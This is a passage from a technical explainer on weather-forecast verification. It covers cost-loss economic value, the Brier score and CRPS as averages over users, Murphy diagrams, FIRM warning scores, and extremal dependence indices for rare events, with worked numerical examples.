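Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used the model to estimate how much an ensemble helps different users. The measure compares a user's average expense E with what it would be under two references. A user who knows only the base rate s would either always protect, at a cost of C per case, or never protect, at an average cost of sL, whichever is cheaper. A user with perfect forecasts would protect only before events, at an average cost of sC. Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that the forecasts achieve:

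V = (E_climatology − E_forecast) / (E_climatology − E_perfect)

Take a user of the four-member ensemble with C/L = 0.1. Any forecast with at least one member above the event threshold has a probability of 0.25 or more, so the user acts when k ≥ 1. In the 1,000 cases this means protecting 300 times, at a total cost of 30L, and missing 14 events, which cost 14L. The total is 44L. Always protecting would cost 100L, as would never protecting, and perfect forecasts would cost 10L. The value is

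V = (100 − 44)/(100 − 10) = 0.62

This is also the Peirce score, H − F, for the same rule. To see why, write θ for C/L and measure all expenses in units of L per case. The user pays θ for every hit and false alarm, and 1 for every miss:

E_forecast = θ[sH + (1 − s)F] + s(1 − H)

If θ = s, the climatological expense is s and the perfect one is s². The forecasts save s(1 − s)(H − F) out of a largest possible saving of s(1 − s), so V = H − F. No user can get a higher value from the same warning rule. False alarms matter more to users with a higher C/L, and misses matter more to those with a lower one.

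### Why an ensemble serves more users

The table gives the value of each of the ensemble's four warning rules to five users.

| C/L | k ≥ 1 | k ≥ 2 | k ≥ 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.42 | −0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | −0.57 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | −2.35 | −0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

No single column suits every user. A yes/no forecast helps a user only if C/L lies between the event's frequency after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes". Outside that range, the user does better by making the same decision every day. Finley's tornado forecasts could have helped users with ratios from 0.009 to 0.28. The rule k ≥ 2 helps users with ratios from 0.04 to 0.44. With all four rules to choose from, the ensemble can help users with ratios from 0.02 to 0.70.

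Real forecasts show the same pattern. According to *Predictability and economic value*, ECMWF's single control forecast of more than 1 mm of rain five days ahead had value in the winter of 2001–02 only for users with cost–loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. The ensemble had value for a much wider range of users. Richardson found in 2000 that for many users the ensemble's probabilities were worth more than a single forecast with a shorter lead time.

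Researchers now apply the measure to AI forecasts too. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses it for extreme weather, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses it to compare an AI ensemble with Aardvark, an AI system that gives a single forecast. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56 and the ensemble for 0.01 to 0.89. For strong winds, the ensemble had a higher peak value (0.34 compared with 0.23) but no value above a ratio of 0.25, while the single forecast had value up to 0.28.

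An ensemble can fail some users in this way if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. In the running example, a user with C/L = 0.20 who trusts the forecasts will act on a probability of 0.25, although the event follows only 15% of those forecasts. That user gets a value of 0.33, but would get 0.43 by acting only when at least two members forecast the event. A user with C/L = 0.60 who trusts the forecasts will act when at least three members forecast the event, which is worse than having no forecast.

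Many published value curves leave out this loss because they use the best threshold for each user, chosen after the outcomes are known. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that its curve shows this maximum potential value, not the value a user with a fixed threshold would have obtained.

### The Brier score as an average over users

The Brier score implies a particular population of users, even though its formula does not contain C or L. Economists use the term regret for how much more a user pays than someone with a perfect forecast. In units of L, the regret is θ for a false alarm. For a miss it is 1 − θ, because the user would have paid for protection even with a perfect forecast.

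Now suppose that users are spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1 and all receive the probability p. Those with θ below p protect and the rest do not. If the event does not occur, the users who protected have regret θ, and the average over everyone is

∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p²/2

If the event occurs, the users who did not protect have regret 1 − θ, and the average is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)²/2

In both cases the result is half the squared error of the forecast. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret of evenly spread users who act on the probabilities as issued. With the running ensemble, these users pay on average 0.037L more per case than they would with perfect forecasts.

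If every user has the same L, the Brier skill score is similarly the total saving of all the users divided by the total that perfect forecasts would save them. The same ensemble forecasts have a skill score of 0.17 for the whole imaginary population and a value of 0.62 for the users they suit best, those with C/L = 0.10.

The CRPS, which integrates the Brier score over all event thresholds, extends this average to every event. Suppose 40 mm of rain fell after the earlier forecast of 12, 31, 58 and 95 mm. For a threshold between 12 and 31 mm, three of the four members predict the event and it occurs, so the squared error is 0.0625. It is 0.25 between 31 and 58 mm, 0.0625 between 58 and 95 mm, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each error by the width of its interval gives

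CRPS = 19 × 0.0625 + 27 × 0.25 + 37 × 0.0625 = 10.25 mm

The CRPS thus averages over users with every cost-loss ratio and every event threshold. *Summary Verification Measures and Their Interpretation for Ensemble Forecasts* explains that the CRPS skill score is a weighted average of the skill at each threshold. The weights are the reference forecast's Brier scores, so with a climatological reference the median counts about 25 times as much as the 99th percentile. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016) describes a version of the CRPS with adjustable weights, which can emphasise intense rain or strong wind and is still proper.

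### Murphy diagrams

An average can hide that some users gain from a forecast and others lose. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proposed plotting the average regret against C/L in a graph they call a Murphy diagram, where lower curves are better. Many researchers double the regret so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score.

In the running example, the regret curve for a constant forecast of 0.10 peaks at C/L = 0.10, where the regret is 0.090L per case. The ensemble's regret there is 0.034L. The ensemble's curve is below the constant forecast's for ratios from 0.02 to 0.44 and from 0.50 to 0.57. It is above everywhere else, so users with those ratios would do better to ignore the ensemble. If the forecaster relabels each probability with its observed frequency, the ensemble's curve is below the constant forecast's from 0.02 to 0.70 and never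 above it. Users with ratios between 0.02 and 0.15 gain nothing from the relabelling, because it doesn't change their decisions.

The diagram also helps when scores disagree. Every proper score for event probabilities is a weighted average of the regrets at different cost-loss ratios θ. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its weights are proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so they grow without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. This score would give the running ensemble an infinite penalty, because 14 events occurred after a forecast of 0. The economist Reinhard Selten thought the value judgement implied by such a penalty was unacceptable.

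A forecast whose Murphy curve is below another's at every ratio has the better score under every proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case among one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, where the official US forecasts were better than a Korean system's for every user. The Korean system ranked above a forecast from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but below it on the logarithmic score, because the Korean system's logarithmic score was infinite. When two Murphy curves cross, each forecast is better for some users, so choosing between them requires knowing who the users are.

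### The diagonal score

*Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2022) places the main scores on one square chart. The horizontal axis is the event threshold, from common events on the left to rare ones on the right. The vertical axis is 1 − C/L, so users with large potential losses are at the top. The CRPS covers the whole square, and the Brier score covers one vertical line because its event is fixed.

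The diagonal score, which Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues introduced in 2018, follows the line from the bottom left to the top right. It pairs each event with the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's base rate, so rare events are paired with users whose potential loss is large relative to the cost of protection. For an event with base rate s, the penalty is s for a false alarm and 1 − s for a miss. With s = 0.10, the ensemble in the running example has an average penalty of (214 × 0.10 + 14 × 0.90)/1,000 = 0.034, compared with 0.09 for any constant forecast. The proportional improvement is again 0.62, which equals the Peirce score. The full diagonal score averages such penalties over all base rates.

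Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that this construction is both proper and equitable. Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof that no score can be both does not apply here, because it assumed that the score changes smoothly with the forecast, and the diagonal penalty changes abruptly when the forecast probability crosses the base rate.

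The drawback is that nothing else about the probability affects the score. At a base rate of 0.10, forecasts of 0.11 and 0.95 get the same score, so a forecaster could be badly wrong without penalty. A further problem with daily rainfall is that the score is equitable only if it leaves out base rates that no rainfall threshold can produce. At Sydney Airport, 65% of days are dry, so no threshold gives an event with a base rate between 0.35 and 1.

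With scores of this kind, the best yes/no forecast also varies from place to place. If the chance of rain is 15%, the best forecast is "rain" where it rains on 10% of days and "no rain" where it rains on 30%. Taggart and Loveday found a similar effect in SEEPS, a three-category score that many centres use to compare rainfall forecasts from physical and AI models. The best forecast under SEEPS can be much wetter in a dry climate than in a wet one, even when the predicted distributions are identical.

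### Users who do not fit the model

An even spread of users from 0 to 1 is hard to defend. It implies that half of them pay more than 50% of the potential loss for protection, whereas the published estimates for raisins, orchards and roads are all below 0.13. The assumed spread can considerably change how useful a forecast appears. Users of the running ensemble would achieve 48% of the possible saving if they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, compared with 17% for the full range.

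One way to find people's thresholds is to ask them. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues put two imaginary decisions to 74 people at a public event. Most would plan a beach trip five days ahead only if the probability of warm, dry weather exceeded about 70%. They would leave a campsite at much lower probabilities of dangerous wind, and the researchers concluded that a weather presenter should certainly raise the alarm when that probability reaches 30%.

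Rodwell and colleagues used these answers as weights in a User Brier Score. This score divides the users' average regret by the regret they would have if every forecast were certain and wrong, and it equals the ordinary Brier score when users' thresholds are evenly spread. For ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from 1995 to 2018, the User Brier Score was worse than the ordinary Brier score for both decisions, largely because few people had high thresholds. The User Brier Score generally improved over the period. For the campers, much of the improvement came from fewer cases in which no member predicted the strong wind that followed.

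The reliability of the weights depends on the reliability of the answers. The participants were probably more familiar with probabilities than most people, although interviews with the general public gave similar results. One person with a high threshold would have stayed at the campsite for the adventure, but admitted to rarely camping. Such inexperience is common with rare, dangerous weather, so the threshold users state may not be the best one for them.

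Another objection is that protection rarely removes the whole loss. The model can allow for this by comparing the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. If protection costs 10 and reduces a loss of 100 to 40, it prevents a loss of 60, so the threshold is 10/60 ≈ 0.17 instead of 0.10. The formula for V is the same with this new ratio.

Users may also care about more than their average expense. Suppose a farmer with savings of 100 can pay 9 to avoid a loss of 90. The cost-loss ratio is 0.10. If the farmer values money by its square root, so that each further unit matters less, protecting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

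(√100 − √91)/(√100 − √10) = 0.067

A risk-averse farmer acts at a lower forecast probability than the cost-loss ratio. *Predictability and economic value* shows that the rest of the theory holds when money is replaced with utilities that reflect this risk aversion, but someone still has to determine those utilities.

Some decisions have more than two options. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) simulated a wind-farm operator choosing among 11 amounts of power to promise, as well as decisions about frost and heat protection. It compared ECMWF's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, and found that their ranking could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions and had to invent their own, so the results show that rankings depend on the task, but they don't settle which model a real operator should use.

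Raeth and Ludwig also check whether users can trust the costs a forecast implies. In the running example, the user with C/L = 0.10 would expect to spend 30L on protection and lose nothing on the other 700 occasions, because the forecast probability was 0. The actual expense was 44L. Relative economic value does not measure this gap, which matters to anyone setting a budget or an insurance premium.

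### Scores for public warnings

Many people receive a warning instead of a probability, so they never choose a threshold. The forecasting service has to choose one for everybody, and its performance targets can distort the choice. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, describe the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's annual targets for fire weather warnings, which are a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4. If, late in the year, a region has plenty of hits but too many false alarms, forecasters can best meet the targets by warning only when a fire danger is nearly certain.

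Taggart and colleagues propose the FIRM (fixed risk multicategorical) framework, in which the service decides in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, C/L is 0.25, and forecasters get their best expected score by warning whenever the probability exceeds 25%. For warnings with several levels, the score adds up the penalties at each level, with larger weights for more dangerous levels. The threshold stays the same however rare the event is and however the season has gone, whereas the best threshold for the Peirce score falls as the event becomes rarer.

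They tested the framework on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with warning levels at 50 and 100 mm. Errors at the upper level counted four times as much as errors at the lower one, and misses counted three times as much as false alarms. Over 78,713 forecasts, the penalties added up to 555 for an automated system and 567 for the official forecasts edited by meteorologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official one. The official forecasts would have scored 7% better if warnings had been issued at a probability of 34% instead of 25%, which means their probabilities of heavy rain were too high. The automated system did best with warnings issued at 16%.

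The framework can also reduce the penalty for near misses. If the service chooses a margin of 10 mm, a false alarm on a day when 48 mm falls gets only a fifth of the penalty for one on a dry day. This restores some of the information lost by reducing rainfall amounts to a yes-or-no event, but the best warning rule then depends on the forecast amounts as well as the probability of exceeding 50 mm.

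Australian researchers have since used FIRM for heatwave warnings, in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), and for thunderstorm outlooks. Loveday and colleagues point out that it can fairly compare outlooks issued in categories with forecasts issued as probabilities, because one can convert the probabilities to categories using the same thresholds. The service and the public still have to choose the level of risk. Taggart and colleagues suggest consulting the community, and expect that early warnings should often require a higher probability so that fewer have to be withdrawn.

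### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

A farmer deciding when to plant before the monsoon is waiting for a favourable event, rather than guarding against a harmful one as in the usual problem. Suppose planting just before the rains arrive brings a gain G, and planting too early wastes seed and labour worth K. Planting is worthwhile if the probability of the rains exceeds K/(K + G). If K is three times G, the threshold is 75%. Masiwal and colleagues likewise note that farmers without savings might plant only when the probability is very high.

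Their study therefore began with the decision. They defined the start of the monsoon locally, as the first five-day rainy period typical of the wet season there, and added a condition to exclude false starts. They then compared six AI models and ECMWF's physical model with the average historical date in 4° by 4° grid cells. They reported misses and false alarms separately because farmers would weigh the two differently.

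Each place has only one monsoon onset a year, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, had six. Masiwal and colleagues extended the test by running the openly available models on 1965 to 1978, before the period on which most were trained. In central India, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' dates were about two days closer to the actual onset than the historical average date was. In the recent period, most were no better than that average at 16 to 30 days. No model was best on every measure and in every region.

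The models' probabilities were generally too high, so farmers who took them at face value would have planted too early. India's agriculture ministry therefore used a calibrated blend of two AI models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, for the text messages it sent to farmers in 2025. The messages gave probabilities, so farmers could apply their own thresholds. That year the rains came very early to the south and then stalled. In forecasts started on 20 May, both models predicted the early rain and the dry period of almost three weeks that followed across much of central India. A farmer who had planted there at the first rain could have lost the seed.

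## Contingency-table measures when the event is rare

Forecasting services often verify the same forecasts at several event thresholds, such as 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain. As the threshold rises, the critical success index and the Gilbert, Heidke and Peirce scores usually fall towards zero, while the proportion correct rises towards one. This happens with both good and bad forecasts, so a low score for an extreme event doesn't show that the forecasts lack skill.

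### Why the scores collapse

The scores collapse because hits disappear faster than events do. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, describe this with a power law. If a is the number of hits, n the number of cases and s the base rate, then for rare events

a/n ≈ κ s^(1/η)

where κ and η are constants for the forecasting system and η is between 0 and 1. The hit rate is a/n divided by s, so it falls to zero unless η is exactly 1. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate had levelled off above zero.

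The table shows the effect for a hypothetical system that issues as many warnings as there are events and has a hit rate of s^0.21. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of a warning before an event divided by the odds of a warning before a non-event.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Proportion correct | Critical success index | Gilbert | Peirce and Heidke | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
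| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.923 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.988 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 97 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.998 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 399 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.9998 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1,975 |

With equal numbers of warnings and events, the critical success index is H/(2 − H), so it falls as the hit rate H falls. The Peirce score, H − F, also falls with H, because the false alarm rate F is already close to zero. The proportion correct is not useful either. At a base rate of 0.01 it is 0.988, compared with 0.980 for the same number of warnings placed at random.

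The odds ratio moves in the opposite direction, rising as the event becomes rarer. Martin Göber and colleagues found this pattern in rainfall forecasts in 2004. They concluded from the rising odds ratio that heavy rain was easier to forecast because it had clearer precursors. Stephenson and colleagues showed that any system with η between ½ and 1 can be expected to produce both a falling Peirce score and a rising odds ratio, so neither trend alone shows whether heavy rain is easier or harder to forecast.

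### Rain at Eskdalemuir

Stephenson and colleagues tested their model on 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in southern Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. The forecasts came from single runs of a weather model with a 12 km grid. They compared these with random forecasts and with persistence forecasts, which predict the same rainfall as in the previous six hours.

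Quantile matching first removed the frequency bias. About 10% of observed totals exceeded 5 mm, for example, so the highest 10% of forecast totals counted as "yes" forecasts for that event. The number of "yes" forecasts then equalled the number of observed events at every threshold.

Above 10 mm, the proportion correct was so close to one for all three sets of forecasts that they were hard to tell apart. The Met Office forecasts still had the highest Peirce and Gilbert scores, followed by persistence and then random forecasts, but the gaps shrank as all the scores approached zero.

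### The extreme dependency score

To compare forecasts of extremes, Stephenson and colleagues measured how quickly the hits disappear. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

ln(a/n) ≈ ln κ + (1/η) ln s

For a very rare event, ln s is so large and negative that ln κ hardly matters, and the ratio ln s/ln(a/n) approaches η. Random forecasts with as many warnings as events have a/n = s², so their ratio is ½. Perfect forecasts have a/n = s and a ratio of 1. Doubling the ratio and subtracting 1 puts random forecasts at 0 and perfect ones at 1, which gives the extreme dependency score:

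EDS = 2 ln s/ln(a/n) − 1

As the event becomes rarer, the score tends to 2η − 1. At Eskdalemuir it levelled off at about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for persistence before the threshold reached 5 mm, and stayed nearly constant at higher thresholds. When the event becomes ten times rarer, the number of hits falls by a factor of about 16 if the score is 0.65 and about 30 if it is 0.35. The factor is 100 for random forecasts and 10 for perfect ones.

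The Met Office forecasts therefore had skill for heavy rain, which the usual scores had hidden. Stephenson and colleagues found this physically plausible because heavy rain often belongs to a storm that a model can predict, whereas light rain can fall almost at random.

### How over-warning raises the score

The EDS depends only on the numbers of hits, events and cases. False alarms do not affect it, so a service can improve its score by warning more often. If it always warns, every event is a hit, so a/n equals s and the score is a perfect 1. Even random warnings can score well. For an event with a base rate of 0.10, warning at random in 30% of cases gives an expected hit rate of 0.30 and an EDS of about 0.31.

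Ferro and Stephenson (2011) showed in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that a forecaster gets the best expected EDS by warning whenever the event has any chance of happening. Stephenson and colleagues had earlier thought the EDS less prone to hedging than the alternatives because its limit does not depend explicitly on frequency bias. They warned, however, that a heavily biased system could score well, and advised publishing the frequency bias alongside the EDS.

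The EDS also depends on the base rate. In an artificial example, Ferro and Stephenson kept the hit rate at 0.55 and the false alarm rate at 0.05 while the base rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The EDS fell from 0.59 to 0.34, although the system distinguished events from non-events as well as before. A service that tracked its EDS from year to year could therefore mistake the effect of more frequent events for a decline in forecast quality.

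### From the EDS to SEDI

In 2009 Robin Hogan and colleagues proposed a symmetric version, the SEDS, which takes false alarms into account. If w is the share of all cases with a warning, then

SEDS = ln(sw)/ln(a/n) − 1

Random forecasts score 0 on the SEDS in a large sample, however often they predict the event. But the SEDS still depends on the base rate, and in Ferro and Stephenson's example it fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

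Ferro and Stephenson removed this dependence by using only H and F. When warnings and events are equally frequent and the event is very rare, F is almost the same as the base rate. Replacing s with F in the EDS gives the extremal dependence index:

EDI = ln(F/H)/ln(FH)

Their other measure, the symmetric extremal dependence index, also includes 1 − F and 1 − H:

SEDI = ln{F(1 − H)/[H(1 − F)]} / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)]

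For very rare events, 1 − F and 1 − H are close to 1, so both indices have the same limit as the EDS. Including these terms makes SEDI symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change its value. Ferro and Stephenson saw no general reason to require this symmetry, so symmetry doesn't settle the choice between the two indices.

In the running example at k ≥ 2, H is 0.62 and F is 0.0867, so

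SEDI = ln 0.0582/ln 0.0187 = (−2.84)/(−3.98) = 0.71

Both indices range from −1 to 1, and random forecasts score 0 in a large sample. In the example with the changing base rate, EDI stayed at 0.67 and SEDI at 0.71, because the mix of events and non-events in the record does not affect either index. The indices can still change when one raises the event threshold, since that changes the forecasting problem and usually H and F too. For the hypothetical system with a hit rate of s^0.21, SEDI falls from 0.77 at a base rate of 0.1 to 0.67 at 0.001, and approaches 0.65 as the base rate goes to zero.

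### Why frequency bias still matters

The table compares the four indices for each of the ensemble's warning rules.

| Warn if | Frequency bias | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k ≥ 1 | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| k ≥ 2 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| k ≥ 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| k = 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Always | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined | undefined |

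SEDI still depends on the decision threshold, ranging from 0.45 to 0.78 although the ensemble is the same in every row. A service judged by SEDI would score best by issuing three warnings for every event. SEDI is harder to hedge than the EDS, because always warning gives a perfect EDS but not a perfect SEDI.

Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend calculating these indices only after adjusting the forecasts so that warnings and events are equally frequent. In the running example, no threshold on the number of members achieves this exactly, but one could warn whenever at least three members predict the event and toss a coin when exactly two do. This gives on average 100 warnings with 48 hits, and a SEDI of 0.63. The adjusted index describes what the system could achieve rather than the warnings that people received, so the original frequency bias needs reporting as well.

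Researchers do not always make this adjustment. *PARDIG* (2026), which describes a method for estimating rainfall from satellite data, reports SEDI values above 0.55 for its method at thresholds up to 25 mm per hour, and much lower values for the comparison products at high intensities. It also shows that the frequency bias of the two weather-model products drops rapidly towards zero above 5 mm per hour. Part of their low SEDI may therefore come from producing too little heavy rain, which a lower threshold for those products could correct, rather than from misplacing the rain.

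*TailWeather* (2026) added a correction to forecasts from FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model. The correction reduced the typical error in week-ahead wind speed forecasts by 30–55%, but SEDI worsened for every hazard, lead time and test year, by as much as 0.45 for extreme wind one day ahead. A smaller average error can therefore come with poorer detection of extremes, though the experiment does not establish why. Comparing frequency bias before and after the correction would show whether the forecasts had stopped reaching extreme values.

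The formula behind a score's name is also worth checking. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses "SEDI" for the share of observed high and low extremes that the model also predicted as extremes. This is a hit rate, so it does not penalize false alarms.

### Few events, fewer hits

Even an index with a useful limit needs enough hits for a reliable estimate. At a base rate of 0.001, the Eskdalemuir record would contain about six events. The EDS would be 0.59 with one hit, 0.73 with two and 0.82 with three, and would fall to its minimum of −1 with none. A single hit gained or lost by chance could therefore change how the system is judged.

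At a base rate of 0.01 there would be about 63 events. Ferro and Stephenson's formula for the standard error then gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 ± 0.09, which is narrow enough to distinguish the Met Office forecasts from persistence. Ferro and Stephenson found similar standard errors for the EDI and SEDI. The interval would be wider if one storm produced several of the events.

SEDI is undefined if any cell of the table is empty, which is common with rare events. The limit of these indices also does not depend on κ. If one system had twice as many hits as another at every threshold, it would correctly warn twice as many people, but both systems would approach the same limit.

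### The case for the Peirce score

Some researchers don't accept that rare events need a special index. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, found no consensus on the right measure. They proposed that a score should correct for chance, judge forecasts against what happened instead of the reverse, and penalise misses more than false alarms. They argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature that meets all three requirements, and they would use the proportion correct only to break ties.

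Their second requirement excludes scores based on the share of warnings that came true. They think performance should be measured against the numbers of events and non-events, because a forecaster can change the warnings but not the weather. To illustrate the third requirement, they compare two forecasters with five hits and 500 correct rejections each. The first has one miss and five false alarms, and the second has five misses and one false alarm. Both are right 98.8% of the time and have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the first has a Peirce score of 0.823 and the second 0.498.

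This does not rule out SEDI, which is missing from Ebert and Milne's list of scores. SEDI also gives random forecasts a score of 0 and uses only H and F. In their example, SEDI is 0.94 for the first forecaster and 0.82 for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as the Peirce score. Their argument is stronger against the Heidke score and the critical success index than against the extremal indices.

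The choice of score affects avalanche warnings. Ebert and Milne re-examined a method that looks for past days with similar snow and weather and forecasts an avalanche if enough of those days had one. The Peirce score was highest when the method required two such avalanche days in Switzerland and three in Scotland. The Heidke score was highest at three and five, which would mean fewer warnings and more missed avalanches.

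But the Peirce score weights misses against false alarms by how often the event occurs, not by the harm each error does. Avalanches occurred in 7% of the Swiss cases and 20% of the Scottish ones, so a miss counted 13 times as much as a false alarm in Switzerland and only four times as much in Scotland. Nothing about the danger to skiers or road users justifies that difference. Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and say that how many warnings are too many depends on the event and on how people respond.

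They also point out that avalanches may be rare on one slope but common across a forecast region of 100 square kilometres or more, so a skier would learn little about a particular slope from a good score for the region.

### Advice and tests since then

Official guidance does not recommend a single index. According to *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), WMO's 2014 guidance on tropical cyclones included the EDI, the Peirce score, the Heidke score and the critical success index among its recommended measures, the lowest of three tiers after "mandatory" and "highly recommended". *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) chose the Peirce score as its main yes/no measure because it does not depend explicitly on the base rate. That makes records with different numbers of events easier to compare, but the score still falls to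 zero as the hit rate does.

Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, compared contingency-table measures on theoretical cases and on wind forecasts from two similar versions of a weather model. They found that the EDI assessed both rare and frequent events consistently, which they had not expected from an index designed for rare events. They also note that it still has some of the known limitations of contingency-table measures.

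The broadest recent test is *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which applied 17 measures to forecasts from physical and machine-learning models. For GraphCast's forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, the SEDI fell from 0.74 to 0.56 as the event threshold rose from the 80th to the 99th percentile, while the SEDS rose from 0.51 to 0.52. Zhao and colleagues considered the SEDS unsuitable because it rose even though rarer events are usually harder to predict.

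That is a weak reason to reject it. The SEDS is meant to measure how quickly hits disappear, which can stay constant while the hit rate falls. SEDI can fall even when hits disappear at a constant rate. For the hypothetical system with a hit rate of s^0.21, it drops from 0.81 to 0.70 over the same range of percentiles. Some of GraphCast's decline may therefore come from the SEDI formula, and some from frequency bias, because the thresholds were percentiles of the observed data and not of each model's own forecasts.

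Zhao and colleagues preferred the ROC skill score, 2 × AUC − 1, because it suits both single forecasts and ensembles. GraphCast's score fell from 0.43 to 0.23. For a single yes/no forecast, however, the ROC skill score equals H − F, the Peirce score, when the ROC points are joined by straight lines, so it falls in the same way. The score for ECMWF's ensemble, whose curve has many points, fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested forecasts only for 2020. At the 99th percentile, each grid point has only about four days of heavy rain a year.

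## Probability measures when the event is rare

### Brier scores close to zero

The Brier score uses the forecast probabilities directly, so it needs no decision threshold and can still be used when hits are scarce. When the event is rare, however, almost any forecast of low probabilities scores close to a perfect 0. If an event occurs on one day in 1,000, a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0 every day has a Brier score of 0.001. Forecasting the correct long-run frequency of 0.001 every day gives a score of 0.000999. The difference is one millionth, although the first forecaster has called the event impossible. The Brier skill score hardly separates the two either, since always forecasting 0 has a skill of −0.001 relative to the base rate.

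At a single station, an event with a 0.1% chance of occurring each day has a 69% chance of not occurring in a given year (0.999³⁶⁵ = 0.69). In a year without the event, a forecaster who always says 0 gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Correct probabilities usually score above 0, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that a score of 0 can be a sign of serious error, because it requires every forecast to have been 0 or 1.

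### Jewson's objection

In 2004 Stephen Jewson argued that the Brier score is a flawed way to choose between two forecasts of a yes/no event, though he accepted that nobody could prove this mathematically. The table illustrates the problem for an event with a true probability of 0.10, giving the expected Brier and logarithmic scores of five forecasts. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

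| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.362 |
| 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.398 |

If an event happens one time in ten, always forecasting a probability of 0 gets a better Brier score than always forecasting 0.25. But anyone who believed the forecast of 0 would be completely unprepared when the event happened, whereas believing the forecast of 0.25 would only make them too cautious. The logarithmic score ranks the forecast of 0.25 higher, because its penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite if the event happens.

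The Brier score ranks them this way because it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability. It penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally (*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, 2011), so 0 and 0.20 tie. According to Serafini, Naylor and colleagues in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), when the true probability is below one-half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.001, forecasting that the event is impossible scores better on average than forecasting 0.003.

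The Brier score remains proper when the event is rare. The correct forecast, 0.10, has the best expected score in the table, so the forecaster has no reason to issue any other probability. But properness does not determine how a score ranks two wrong forecasts, and real forecasts are always somewhat wrong.

A better answer is that the Brier score averages over users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecast of 0 leads users with ratios below 0.10 not to protect when they should, while a forecast of 0.25 leads those in the wider range between 0.10 and 0.25 to protect needlessly. But if users' ratios were spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.125, roughly the range of published estimates for orchards and winter roads, the forecast of 0 would cause about ten times as much avoidable expense as the forecast of 0.25. Jewson's objection is therefore strong when users have much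 to lose and can protect themselves cheaply, which is common with rare and dangerous weather.

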